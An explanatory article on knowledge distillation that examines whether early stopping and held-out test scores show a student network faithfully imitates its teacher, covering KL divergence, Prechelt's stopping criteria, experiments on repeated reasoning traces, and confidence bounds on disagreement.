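# Early stopping and held-out data in distillation, and whether they ensure faithful imitation

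## Training one network to imitate another

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers run the teacher on a sample of inputs, record its outputs, and adjust the student's weights until its outputs on the same inputs closely match the teacher's. They usually do this because a small student is faster and costs less to run for many users than a large teacher.

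A student can fit the recorded sample closely and still behave differently on other inputs. Developers guard against this in the standard way, by holding back part of the recorded data, ending training when the match on that part stops improving (early stopping), and reporting a final score on data that played no part in training. What developers can conclude from this score about the student's behaviour on other inputs depends a good deal on the setup, starting with what the student has to match.

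### Three kinds of imitation target

The input may be an image, a prompt together with the text so far, or a robot's latest observation. The word "context" covers all of these. Suppose a teacher sorts animal photographs into three classes, and for one blurred picture its probabilities are cat 0.70, dog 0.25 and fox 0.05. A developer can choose among three imitation targets for that picture:

- the full probabilities, 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05;
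- the top choice alone, "cat", with a probability of 1;
- a sampled output, meaning one class drawn at random with the teacher's probabilities, usually "cat" but one time in four "dog".

The result of perfect imitation depends on the training target. A student that perfectly fits the full probabilities gives the same probabilities as the teacher on this picture. A student that perfectly fits the top choice assigns all its probability to "cat" and loses the teacher's 0.25 for "dog". Sampled outputs preserve the 0.25 only across many draws, so the student needs many of them, on this picture or similar ones, before its probabilities settle near the teacher's.

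Distillation is more complicated for language models because their outputs are long. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) describes two ways of imitating a translation model. In word-level distillation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities at every position of a given sentence. Sequence-level distillation is simpler. The trained teacher translates every sentence in the training set, and the student trains on those translations as though people had written them. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, lists "soft" and "hard" distillation as other names for the two methods.

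For each source sentence, Kim and Rush trained the student on the best translation they could find with beam search, which extends several promising partial sentences in parallel. This translation approximated the teacher's most probable one, but in their German–English data it held on average only 1.3 percent of the teacher's probability. Students trained this way still did better than word-level students on English-to-German translation, and about as well on Thai-to-English.

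As Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, a developer can train on a teacher's text without access to its full probabilities, so anyone who can query a model can collect training data from it. Matching probabilities token by token also requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, as Lambert mentions in *Lecture 7* of a course on language-model training.

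### The distillation loss and two measures of closeness

Training needs a single number to reduce, the loss. The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score for each class, the logit $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, built their method around a softmax with a temperature $T$:

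$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher $T$ flattens them. An example from *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) shows why flattening helps. With logits of 10, 20 and 30, the third class gets a probability of 0.9999 at $T = 1$, the second about 4 in 100,000 and the first about 2 in a billion. A student can get the two small probabilities badly wrong with almost no increase in its loss. At $T = 10$ the same logits give 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so putting the unlikely classes in the wrong order noticeably raises the loss. Ba and Caruana skipped the softmax and fitted the student's logits to the teacher's by squared difference. Hinton and colleagues showed that their loss approaches this one at high temperatures, provided the logits for each example average zero.

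Write $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's. The distillation loss on one context is

$$L = -T^2 \sum_i p_i(T)\,\log q_i(T)$$

and training reduces its average over the training contexts. Teacher and student use the same temperature during training, and afterwards the student runs at $T = 1$. The factor $T^2$ is bookkeeping. Raising the temperature shrinks the corrections to the weights by roughly $1/T^2$, which would upset the balance when a developer mixes this loss with an ordinary one on the correct labels. Hinton and colleagues recommended such a mixture, with a small weight on the correct labels. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, set that weight to zero in their main experiments, because they wanted to study imitation by itself.

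At $T = 1$ the loss is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, and it splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how spread out the teacher's probabilities are, and the student cannot change it. Training can reduce only the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and positive otherwise. A perfect student therefore does not reach a loss of zero. On the blurred photograph its loss would be 0.75, using natural logarithms, all of it the teacher's entropy. A raw held-out loss is hard to read as a measure of imitation until one subtracts this entropy.

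The form above, often called forward KL, weights each class by the teacher's probability for it. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives reverse KL. Song and Zheng explain that reverse KL penalises a student for putting probability on outputs that have low probability under the teacher.

A cruder measure is top-1 agreement, the share of contexts on which teacher and student give the same first choice. Stanton and colleagues report both measures, each averaged over the test contexts. The two can come apart, as three invented students show on the blurred photograph:

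| | Cat | Dog | Fox | KL divergence, teacher to student | Same first choice as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | | |
| Student A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | yes |
| Student B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.32 | yes |
| Student C | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.14 | no |

Student B has the same first choice as the teacher but ranks dog and fox in the opposite order. Student C is closer to the teacher by KL divergence, but its first choice is "dog".

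### From model compression to training on a stronger model's text

The method began as a way to shrink ensembles, which are collections of models that pool their predictions. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) observed that the best-performing models were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, too large and slow for many uses, and presented a way to compress them. As Ba and Caruana describe it, the procedure is to pass unlabelled data through the large model, collect its scores, and train a small network on them. Some of these networks had a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and were often just as accurate. In 2015 Hinton and colleagues introduced temperature and the name "distillation". On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the plain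 way and 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened probabilities.

Lambert separates the technical meaning of "distillation", matching a teacher's full probabilities, from today's looser, everyday one, training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is a well-known case of the everyday kind, in which the developers fine-tuned six existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, for two to three passes over 800,000 examples. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by The Straits Times in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, found that this practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and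 turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of a Qwen model.

In robotics, the same supervised problem is called behaviour cloning. The context is the robot's observation, and the target is the action that an expert took. The expert may be a person or another program. The mathematics of fitting is the same. A robot's actions also affect what it observes next, just as the words a language model generates become part of its later input.

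### Overfitting and the three-way split

A network with enough weights can overfit, meaning that it fits patterns that occur by chance in its training sample and don't hold elsewhere. Typically, the training loss keeps falling while the loss on new data levels off or rises. The standard defence is to divide the data into three parts before training starts.

Developers use the training set to adjust the weights. They use the validation set to choose the temperature, the network size, and the checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Early stopping is one of these choices. They use the test set only once, after every choice is final, to estimate performance. A separate test set is necessary because choosing by validation score is a mild form of fitting to the validation set. Out of fifty checkpoints, the one with the best validation score probably owes some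 of its lead to luck on that particular set.

How the data is split also matters. The TIMIT speech recordings that Ba and Caruana used are split by speaker, with 462 speakers for training, 50 for the development set (another name for a validation set) and 24 for the final test set. This tests whether a network can cope with new voices. If sentences from one speaker appeared in both the training and held-out data, a network might do well by recognising the voice.

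In distillation, the teacher supplies the labels and can label any context, so a developer isn't limited to data that people have annotated. Ba and Caruana added a million unlabelled images to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. For TIMIT, they had no extra unlabelled data and had to reuse the recordings the teacher had trained on. They considered this a handicap because a teacher is more likely to have overfitted on its own training points, and its outputs there are a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere. In either case, the student and its scores depend on a single collection of sampled contexts for which somebody ran the teacher and kept its outputs.

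### Fidelity and task accuracy

A held-out score can compare the student with the teacher or with the truth. Suppose the blurred photograph shows a fox, but the teacher's first choice is "cat". A student that also answers "cat" scores higher on fidelity, which is closeness to the teacher whether right or wrong, and lower on task accuracy, which is how often the answers are correct. Jagielski and colleagues (2019) drew this distinction in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* for model extraction, the copying of someone else's model by querying it. Accuracy matters to a thief who wants a useful product, but an attacker who wants to study the original through its copy needs fidelity.

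A student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher can differ widely. If a teacher classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly, a student that repeats all 100 of its answers, mistakes included, has 90 percent accuracy and complete agreement. Another student that gets the teacher's ten failures right but fails on ten different photographs also has 90 percent accuracy, but it agrees with the teacher on only 80. In the MNIST result, the teacher with 67 errors and the student with 74 could disagree on anywhere from 7 to 141 test images, and the error counts alone don't determine how many.

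High agreement can also mislead, because two accurate models often agree even when neither has learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues describe three independent models with accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 percent. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60 percent of points, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70 percent. As a control, they train a second student from an independent teacher. If this student agrees with the original teacher about as often as the original student does, the agreement reflects general competence.

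A developer who only wants a good classifier will welcome a student that corrects its teacher. Fidelity becomes essential when the student has to inherit a property that people have established in the teacher, such as robustness or well-calibrated uncertainty, two of the properties Stanton and colleagues mention.

### The argument from a good held-out score

Hinton and colleagues described the aim of distillation as training a small model to generalise in the same way as the large one. It would be convenient if the held-out score showed whether this had succeeded. Stanton and colleagues state a more modest expectation, that a student that matches its teacher on a comprehensive set of distillation data should also match it on the test data.

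A bolder argument extends the match from the test data to every context. Its conclusion comes near to what *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), following Jagielski and colleagues, describes as functional equivalence, where the copy gives the original's output on each input; fidelity in that paper's sense concerns closeness on a specific distribution of data. "Faithful everywhere" is slightly weaker than functional equivalence, since it allows small differences, but it covers the same ground. The argument has five premises:

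1. The held-out data are fresh and played no part in any choice.
2. The score measures agreement with the teacher.
3. Agreement on single outputs carries over to whole rollouts, that is, to runs in which the student's own outputs determine the contexts it meets next.
4. The contexts that the student meets in use resemble the sampled ones.
5. A small average disagreement rules out serious disagreement anywhere.

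From these it concludes that a good held-out score shows faithful imitation everywhere.

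## Early stopping when the labels come from a teacher

Early stopping is the usual way to choose a student from its many training checkpoints. Researchers developed the method for networks that learn from measurements or human annotations, which contain errors. A teacher's recorded probabilities have no such errors as a record of the teacher, because running the teacher again on the same context gives the same numbers. This removes one of the main reasons for stopping early, except when the student learns from sampled text, as many language-model students do. Yet in experiments from 2026, such students kept getting better at their tasks long after their validation loss had begun to rise.

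### The procedure step by step

A developer first chooses an evaluation interval, for instance 500 updates to the weights or one epoch (a full pass over the training set), and a number called the patience. Training then goes as follows:

1. Train on the training set for one interval.
2. Compute the average loss on the validation set, leaving the weights alone.
3. If this loss is the lowest so far, save a checkpoint and set a counter to zero. Otherwise add one to the counter.
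4. If the counter has reached the patience, stop. If not, go back to step 1.
5. After stopping, restore the saved checkpoint and discard the later weights.

Suppose eight consecutive evaluations would give validation losses of 0.80, 0.62, 0.55, 0.57, 0.56, 0.58, 0.54 and 0.60. With a patience of 3, training stops after the sixth evaluation and the developer keeps the third checkpoint, which has a loss of 0.55. With a patience of 4, training reaches the seventh checkpoint, which has a loss of 0.54.

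Software packages don't all define patience the same way. The documentation of one early-stopping package on JuliaHub defines it as a number of consecutive increases in the loss, five by default. On the losses above, that rule would not stop training even with a patience of 2, because the rises and falls alternate.

In distillation, the teacher also labels the validation data, so step 2 measures how well the student imitates the teacher on contexts outside the student's training data. The teacher's entropy adds the same amount to every checkpoint's loss, so it does not affect which checkpoint has the lowest loss.

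### Prechelt's stopping criteria

The simplest rule is to stop the first time the validation error goes up. Prechelt (1998), in *Early Stopping*, described a real training run on which this rule works badly. The validation error passed through 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400, and the lowest was at epoch 205. But training to epoch 400 took about seven times as long as stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, and lowered the validation error by only 1.1 percent.

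Prechelt compared three families of criteria. Write $E_{va}(t)$ for the validation error after epoch $t$ and $E_{opt}(t)$ for the lowest validation error up to then. The generalisation loss is the percentage by which the current error exceeds the best:

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)} - 1\right)$$

The criterion $GL_\alpha$ stops training once $GL(t)$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. The second family, $PQ_\alpha$, divides $GL(t)$ by a measure of how fast the training error is still changing (how far its average over the last five epochs lies above its minimum over those epochs), because a network that is still learning quickly may recover from a rise in validation error. The third, $UP_s$, stops when the validation error has risen over $s$ successive strips of five epochs, regardless of the size of the increases. The consecutive-increase version of patience derives from this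 criterion. In every case the developer keeps the weights with the lowest validation error, not the last ones.

The test covered 12 real datasets, each split three ways, and 12 network shapes, with three runs of each combination, 1,296 runs in all. Prechelt recorded where each of 14 criteria would have stopped every run. Five of them show the trade-off:

| Criterion | Training time (GL₂ = 1) | Test error (GL₂ = 1) | Runs in which it found the lowest validation error of all 14 |
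|---|---|---|---|
| UP₂ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL₂ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP₄ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL₅ | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| PQ₃ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

The bottom row has about 4 percent lower test error than the top row, but training takes about four times as long. Much of the extra training brings no improvement. On average, training with PQ₃ continued for more than three times as long as it took to reach the checkpoint that was finally kept. Prechelt advised using a fast criterion unless an improvement of a few percent justifies the longer training. All the GL criteria performed poorly on one dataset, and one of that dataset's three splits was the only split in the collection that was chronological rather than random.

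These networks had at most 32 units in a layer and the largest dataset had 7,200 examples, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a modern language model. Prechelt also assumed that examples were scarce, and suggested in practice returning the validation examples to the training set and retraining from scratch for the chosen time. A developer with a teacher can usually label more contexts instead.

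### Why stopping helps with noisy labels

The effect already appears in a model with a single coefficient. Let the labels be $y = wx + \text{noise}$, and let the student predict $ax$, starting from $a = 0$. The loss is half the average squared error, $\lambda$ is the average of $x^2$ over the training sample, and $\hat w$ is the least-squares solution, the value of $a$ that fits the sample best. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

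$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \eta\lambda\,(\hat w - a_t)$$

Each step closes the same fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the remaining gap, so after $t$ steps

$$a_t = s\,\hat w, \qquad s = 1 - (1-\eta\lambda)^t$$

Stopping early therefore shrinks the least-squares solution towards zero. That solution is itself off target. Because of the noise in the labels, $\hat w$ scatters around the true $w$ with some variance $v$, and the expected squared error of the student's coefficient is

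$$\mathbb{E}(a_t - w)^2 = (1-s)^2 w^2 + s^2 v$$

The first term is the squared bias, the error from not having trained long enough. It falls with every step. The second is the variance, which grows as the student takes on more of the noise. With $w = 1$, $v = 0.25$ and $\eta\lambda = 0.1$ the sum goes down and then up again:

| Steps | s | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error if v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
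| 5 | 0.41 | 0.349 | 0.042 | 0.391 | 0.349 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.122 | 0.106 | 0.228 | 0.122 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.042 | 0.158 | 0.200 | 0.042 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.229 | 0.231 | 0.002 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value, $s = w^2/(w^2+v)$, which is 0.8 here. Gradient descent reaches it at about 15 steps, where the error is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a student that trains to convergence.

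In general, perfect stopping removes a share $v/(w^2+v)$ of the error at convergence. The variance $v$ is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so 25 times as much data would cut $v$ from 0.25 to 0.01 and the benefit of stopping from 20 percent to 1 percent. Amari, Murata and colleagues (1996), in *Statistical theory of overtraining*, reached a similar conclusion for a class of neural networks that can represent the true relation. They found that with very many examples, early stopping gains little even for someone who knows the best moment to stop.

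A real network has many coefficients, and those with a large $\lambda$ converge first. Training stops at the same time for all of them, which is too late for some and too early for others.

### What a teacher changes, and how the noise comes back

If the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities and can represent the teacher exactly, then $v = 0$. Only the bias is left, as in the last column of the table, so any stopping before convergence does harm. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved a result of this type for linear classifiers with two classes. When the student trains to convergence on the teacher's probabilities for $n$ random examples with $d$ input dimensions, and $n$ is at least $d$, it learns the teacher's weights exactly and agrees with the teacher on all new inputs. With fewer examples, it learns only the part of the teacher's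 weights that the examples determine.

Sampling labels from the teacher brings the noise back. The teacher gives the blurred photograph a 0.70 probability of "cat" on every run, but a label sampled from that probability is either 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Averaging ten draws reduces the variance to 0.021, but a developer who collects text from a language model often keeps only one answer per prompt, out of an enormous number that the teacher might have written.

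A student too small for its teacher has a similar problem even with perfect labels. For example, a teacher might output the cube of its input, while the student can only multiply its input by a constant. A sample with only the input 1 gives a constant of 1. A sample with only the input 2, where the teacher outputs 8, gives a constant of 4, and a sample with one of each gives 3.4. The fitted constant depends on which inputs are in the sample, and this variation adds to $v$ in the formula just as label noise does. Training on the teacher's top choice alone can have the same effect, since the student must then fit abrupt jumps between classes that smooth probabilities don't have.

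Noise can also enter through the input. Hong, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Student-Teacher Learning from Clean Inputs to Noisy Inputs*, studied a student that sees a corrupted version of the teacher's clean input, as when a network must learn to classify grainy photographs. The student was trained to match both the teacher's internal features and the correct answers. In their experiment with wide networks, the lowest test error always came before the end of training. They noted that Phuong and Lampert's results suggest instead that early stopping is unnecessary or even harmful. The two results are compatible because, when the student's input is corrupted, the teacher's output is no longer a fixed function of what the student sees, so $v$ is above zero. Hong and colleagues did not study model compression, and they chose the stopping point by the test error, which biases the comparison in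 favour of early stopping.

### Earlier experiments with soft targets

Hinton and colleagues reported the best-known case of distillation without early stopping. They trained a speech network with 85 million parameters on 3 percent of the available recordings, about 20 million examples. With ordinary labels, its accuracy on test frames (short slices of sound) peaked at 44.5 percent and then dropped sharply, so they had to stop early. With a teacher's probabilities as labels, the same network, trained on the same recordings, converged at 57.0 percent. Training on all the recordings gave 58.9 percent.

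The result fits the formula, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. The teacher had trained on the full set, so its probabilities also passed on information from the other 97 percent of the recordings. A cleaner test would be to train one student on the teacher's probabilities and another on labels sampled from those probabilities.

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, trained students for much longer. They distilled a large image classifier into a smaller one, ResNet-50, and compared ways of presenting the images. Developers commonly run the teacher once per image, store the result, and then train the student on random crops of that image, so the stored label belongs to a different picture from the one the student sees. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs, students with stored labels started overfitting after 600 epochs. When teacher and student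 saw the same crop every time, accuracy improved throughout training. The best version also blended pairs of images, which gave the student a practically endless supply of images with exact labels. On small datasets it showed no overfitting after a million epochs. In the longest ImageNet run in this comparison, the student reached 82.3 percent accuracy, close to the teacher's 83.0.

One of their comparisons shows the limits of the one-coefficient model. In the simplest setup with stored labels, teacher and student saw the identical resized image, so every label was exact. This setup still did worst of all on a flower dataset with 1,020 training images. The students with stored labels fitted their training targets much more closely than the others and generalised worse. A large network can match exact labels on a thousand contexts and still behave in many different ways elsewhere, so a low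 $v$ protects a student only if the contexts are varied enough to constrain its behaviour on other inputs.

The benefit of long training of this kind has not clearly carried over to language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) directly discusses how its results contradict those of Beyer and colleagues. For a student of a given size and a large number of tokens, distillation from the best-chosen teacher performed the same as ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and distillation from other teachers performed worse.

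In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) applied early stopping in two less common places, the first being the distillation loss. Their small ImageNet student learned from both correct labels and a teacher, and the teacher helped at first but hurt later. With a ResNet34 teacher, the student's error was 30.8 percent, worse than the 30.2 percent of the same network trained without a teacher. When they dropped the distillation loss partway through and finished training on the correct labels, the error fell to 29.2 percent. But the student's distillation loss on the test set rose from 1.50 to 2.58, which means it imitated the teacher less closely.

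Cho and Hariharan also stopped the teacher early, by giving it a short training schedule. On CIFAR-10, a large DenseNet teacher trained for the full 200 epochs had an error of 4.3 percent, and its student 8.8 percent. With 50 epochs, the teacher's error rose to 5.4 percent, but its student's fell to 8.0 percent. On ImageNet, the student's gain was much smaller, 0.3 points with a ResNet50 teacher. They explain that a small student cannot reproduce the function a large, fully trained teacher has learned, a difficulty that also appears on the training data. Stopping the teacher early does not help someone who wants a faithful copy of a particular model, because the student then imitates a different, weaker model.

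### Repeating a few hundred reasoning traces

Language-model students often train on reasoning traces, in which the teacher writes out its working over thousands of tokens before answering. The traces are text sampled from the teacher, usually one per problem. Under the one-coefficient model, many passes over the same examples should do the most damage in this setting, and a validation set should be most useful.

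Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found instead that students did much better when trained many times on a few traces than once on many. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, another name for such traces.) They took three pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and fixed the number of weight updates at up to 51,200, with one trace per update. With 51,200 updates, a model can see 51,200 different traces once, 400 traces 128 times, or anything in between. They tested the students on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 model scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher, depending on the benchmark, after 128 epochs on 400 traces than after one epoch on 51,200.

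The averages over the three benchmarks, in percent, show how the effect depends on the model:

| Epochs | Traces | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, training-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 76.6 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 96.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 99.9 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100 |

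The comparison was fair to the single-epoch runs. Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate in the one-epoch setting and used it for all of that model's runs. Each run also had its own complete schedule, so no result comes from partway through a longer run. They list only one random seed, but differences of about 20 points in three models are unlikely to be due to chance.

The Olmo3 model's loss on 1,000 held-out traces rose substantially with the number of epochs, while its training loss approached zero. A developer who picked the run with the lowest validation loss would have kept one of the weakest.

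Much of the gain came from students completing more of their answers. A model that reaches the limit of 30,000 tokens before giving an answer gets no credit. Averaged over the benchmarks, students trained for one epoch completed 24 percent of their answers, and those trained for 32 epochs completed about 89 percent. On GPQA, Olmo3 finished 31 percent of its attempts after one epoch, 62 percent after four and 99 percent after sixteen. The share of finished attempts that were correct hardly changed, at 43, 46 and 41 percent. This doesn't quite prove that the reasoning stayed the same, because the few questions that the one-epoch student finished may have been easier. But on this benchmark, overall accuracy rose from 13 to 40 percent, closely following the rise in completed answers.

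Kopiczko and colleagues also found that training on traces that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct ones. After 16 epochs, students trained on the wrong traces scored 40.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 37.3 percent for those trained on the correct ones. This suggests that the students were not mainly learning correct mathematics. The researchers suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the pretrained model already had, though they leave the cause as an open problem.

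The proposed stopping rule uses training-token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training traces for which the student's first choice is the token that comes next. The developer adds epochs until this accuracy is close to 100 percent, at which point the benefits level off. The rule works well for Olmo3 but stops Qwen3-4B too late. Qwen3-4B did best at 8 epochs, with a token accuracy of 96.1 percent, and its performance had fallen by more than 3 points by the time token accuracy reached 99.9 percent. At 128 epochs it had lost most of its gain. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also declined after peaking at 16 epochs. Full memorisation looks more like an upper limit on useful repetition than a target, so a developer still needs a held-out test of the task to find the peak below it.

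Repetition made the students much better at solving problems but worse at reproducing the distribution of text they had learned from, and the rising validation loss correctly indicated this decline in fidelity. The held-out traces came from the same collection as the training traces, so, apart from sampling error, a rising loss on them means a growing KL divergence from the source of the traces to the student. The students also became more confident on the held-out text while predicting it less well.

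### Replications and objections

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same advantage with a different model, a different teacher and a budget of 640 updates. (SFT, supervised fine-tuning, is further training on example answers.) Eight epochs on about 2,500 traces gave 61.7 percent on AIME 2024 and 59.9 percent on GPQA, while one epoch on about 20,000 gave 48.0 and 46.8 percent. More data still helped when it was repeated. Eight epochs on all 20,000 traces gave the best results, 66.0 and 63.3 percent, but used larger batches and therefore eight times as much computation.

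They also followed single runs over time. On several benchmarks outside mathematics, the student first became worse than the model it started from, then recovered and overtook it. Its answers grew very long during the dip and shortened again afterwards. Early stopping with a short patience would end such a run at the bottom of the dip, even if the developer were monitoring the right quantity. Real overfitting appeared under the most aggressive schedule, 16 epochs at a high and constant learning rate, where performance fell broadly, including in mathematics.

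Repeating training data does not always help. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) tested two forms of compressed reasoning traces, called composed and implicit. Training on 6,000 examples for 64 epochs instead of one helped with the composed form and hurt with the implicit one, and both gained more from new examples than full-length traces did. In *MeMo* (2026), where a model learns to serve as a memory for a set of documents, accuracy mostly peaked at the second epoch, which the paper attributes to training questions that already overlapped heavily in wording. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) measured clear damage from repeating some documents many times during pretraining, the much longer first stage in which a model learns from general text. The most harmful pattern of repetition depended on the size of the model.

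The most serious objection concerns what happens after training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems in three ways, using the same number of updates each time. The "drilled" model was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each. The second was trained on 4,480 different solutions once each. The third was trained on the drilled model's problems just as often, but with a new solution each time. All three solved about 95 percent of the held-out problems.

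Sheikh next gave each model one epoch of ordinary instruction tuning unrelated to mathematics. The second and third models stayed at about 95 percent, while the drilled one dropped to 86.0. Twenty updates at three times the learning rate lowered the drilled model to 59.3 percent and a version drilled on another model's traces to 33.7. Since the third model was trained on as few problems as the drilled one and did not drop, the repeated texts caused the drop, not the small number of problems. The drilled model's score fell in every run, but the size of the drop varied a great deal.

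The damage was easy to repair. Five updates of reasoning training, using 160 examples in all, reversed almost all of it. Three passes over the solutions had not caused the damage in this model, and mixing 6 percent of the original solutions into a gentler later stage prevented it. Still, a developer who passes on a drilled student cannot control what others do with it, and cannot detect the risk from its accuracy at that point. The drilled model did differ on a measure of imitation, giving the original model's solutions about 10 percent less probability per token. But this was an imperfect warning, because another model, which Sheikh had made three-quarters as overconfident without any repetition, was not damaged.

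### When validation loss is a sound signal to stop

Loss can rise while multiple-choice accuracy improves, because accuracy depends only on which option is most probable, while loss depends on how probable the right option is. For example, on ten two-option questions, an early checkpoint might give the right option a probability of 0.6 on eight questions and 0.4 on two. It gets 80 percent right, with an average loss of 0.59. A later checkpoint gives the right option 0.99 on nine questions and 0.001 on the last. It gets 90 percent right, but its average loss is 0.70, nearly all of it from the one confident mistake. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) gives this kind of explanation for pretrained models whose benchmark scores kept improving after their validation loss had started to rise.

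The pattern also appears outside reasoning traces. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a small network learns which language model should handle a request. Over 20 runs, its validation loss was lowest at epochs 4 to 5, but its F1 score, a measure of correct decisions, levelled off only between epochs 7 and 12. The developers based early stopping on routing accuracy, with a patience of 3, which ended training between epochs 10 and 14. They then corrected the network's overconfident probabilities in a separate step. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), the agents' validation loss reached its minimum within the first few epochs of a 50-epoch run, while their success at household tasks in a text game could keep rising, with occasional sharp drops.

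In other settings, validation loss is a good guide to accuracy. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight ways of pretraining a 150-million-parameter model on limited data. Every method that lowered the validation loss also raised average accuracy on five benchmarks above the baseline's 41.0 percent, although ranking the methods by loss and by accuracy did not give exactly the same order.

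Validation loss against the teacher is the right thing to monitor for fidelity, because it measures how closely the student imitates the teacher. The validation contexts must be new to the student, and the teacher must label exactly the input that the student sees. The teacher's full probabilities are preferable to sampled text, which gives a noisier estimate from the same number of contexts. If contexts are plentiful and the student is large enough, the loss may never rise, and the stopping rule then adds only the computation needed for the evaluations. If the loss does rise for more than a brief period, the student is getting worse at imitating the teacher on contexts like those in the validation set, regardless of its benchmark scores.

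A developer who mainly wants a student that solves problems should have it write complete answers to held-out problems and use the share it gets right to decide when to stop training. Recording how many answers the student finishes also helps, because much of the gain from repetition came from finishing more of them. The checkpoint chosen this way may come many epochs after the one with the lowest loss, so the developer has to measure its fidelity to the teacher separately.

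## What a validation or test score establishes

The argument for faithful imitation assumes that the held-out data are fresh and played no part in any choice. In distillation, a developer can usually ensure this, because making a new test set often takes little more than running the teacher again, but the assumption is also easy to violate without noticing. When it holds, a test score puts an upper limit on the student's average disagreement with the teacher over the distribution that the test contexts came from, meaning their source and how often each kind of context appears. The limit does not apply to any particular context or to contexts from another source.

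### The limit after a perfect score

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 contexts independently, and the student's first choice matches the teacher's on every one. The true rate of disagreement $r$ may still be above zero. The chance of a perfect score is $(1-r)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5 percent when $r$ is about 3 in 10,000 and is even lower for larger $r$. The 95 percent upper bound on $r$ is therefore about 3 in 10,000. For $n$ contexts without a disagreement, the bound is about $3/n$.

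A student at this limit would disagree with its teacher 30,000 times in 100 million uses. A few disagreements in the test set raise the limit further:

| Disagreements in 10,000 contexts | 95% upper bound, per 10,000 | Disagreements this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 47,000 |
| 10 | 17 | 170,000 |
| 100 | 118 | 1,180,000 |

To get the bound down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million contexts without a single disagreement.

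The 95 percent refers to the method, which would give a correct bound at least 95 percent of the time if developers kept applying it, each time to a fresh test set.

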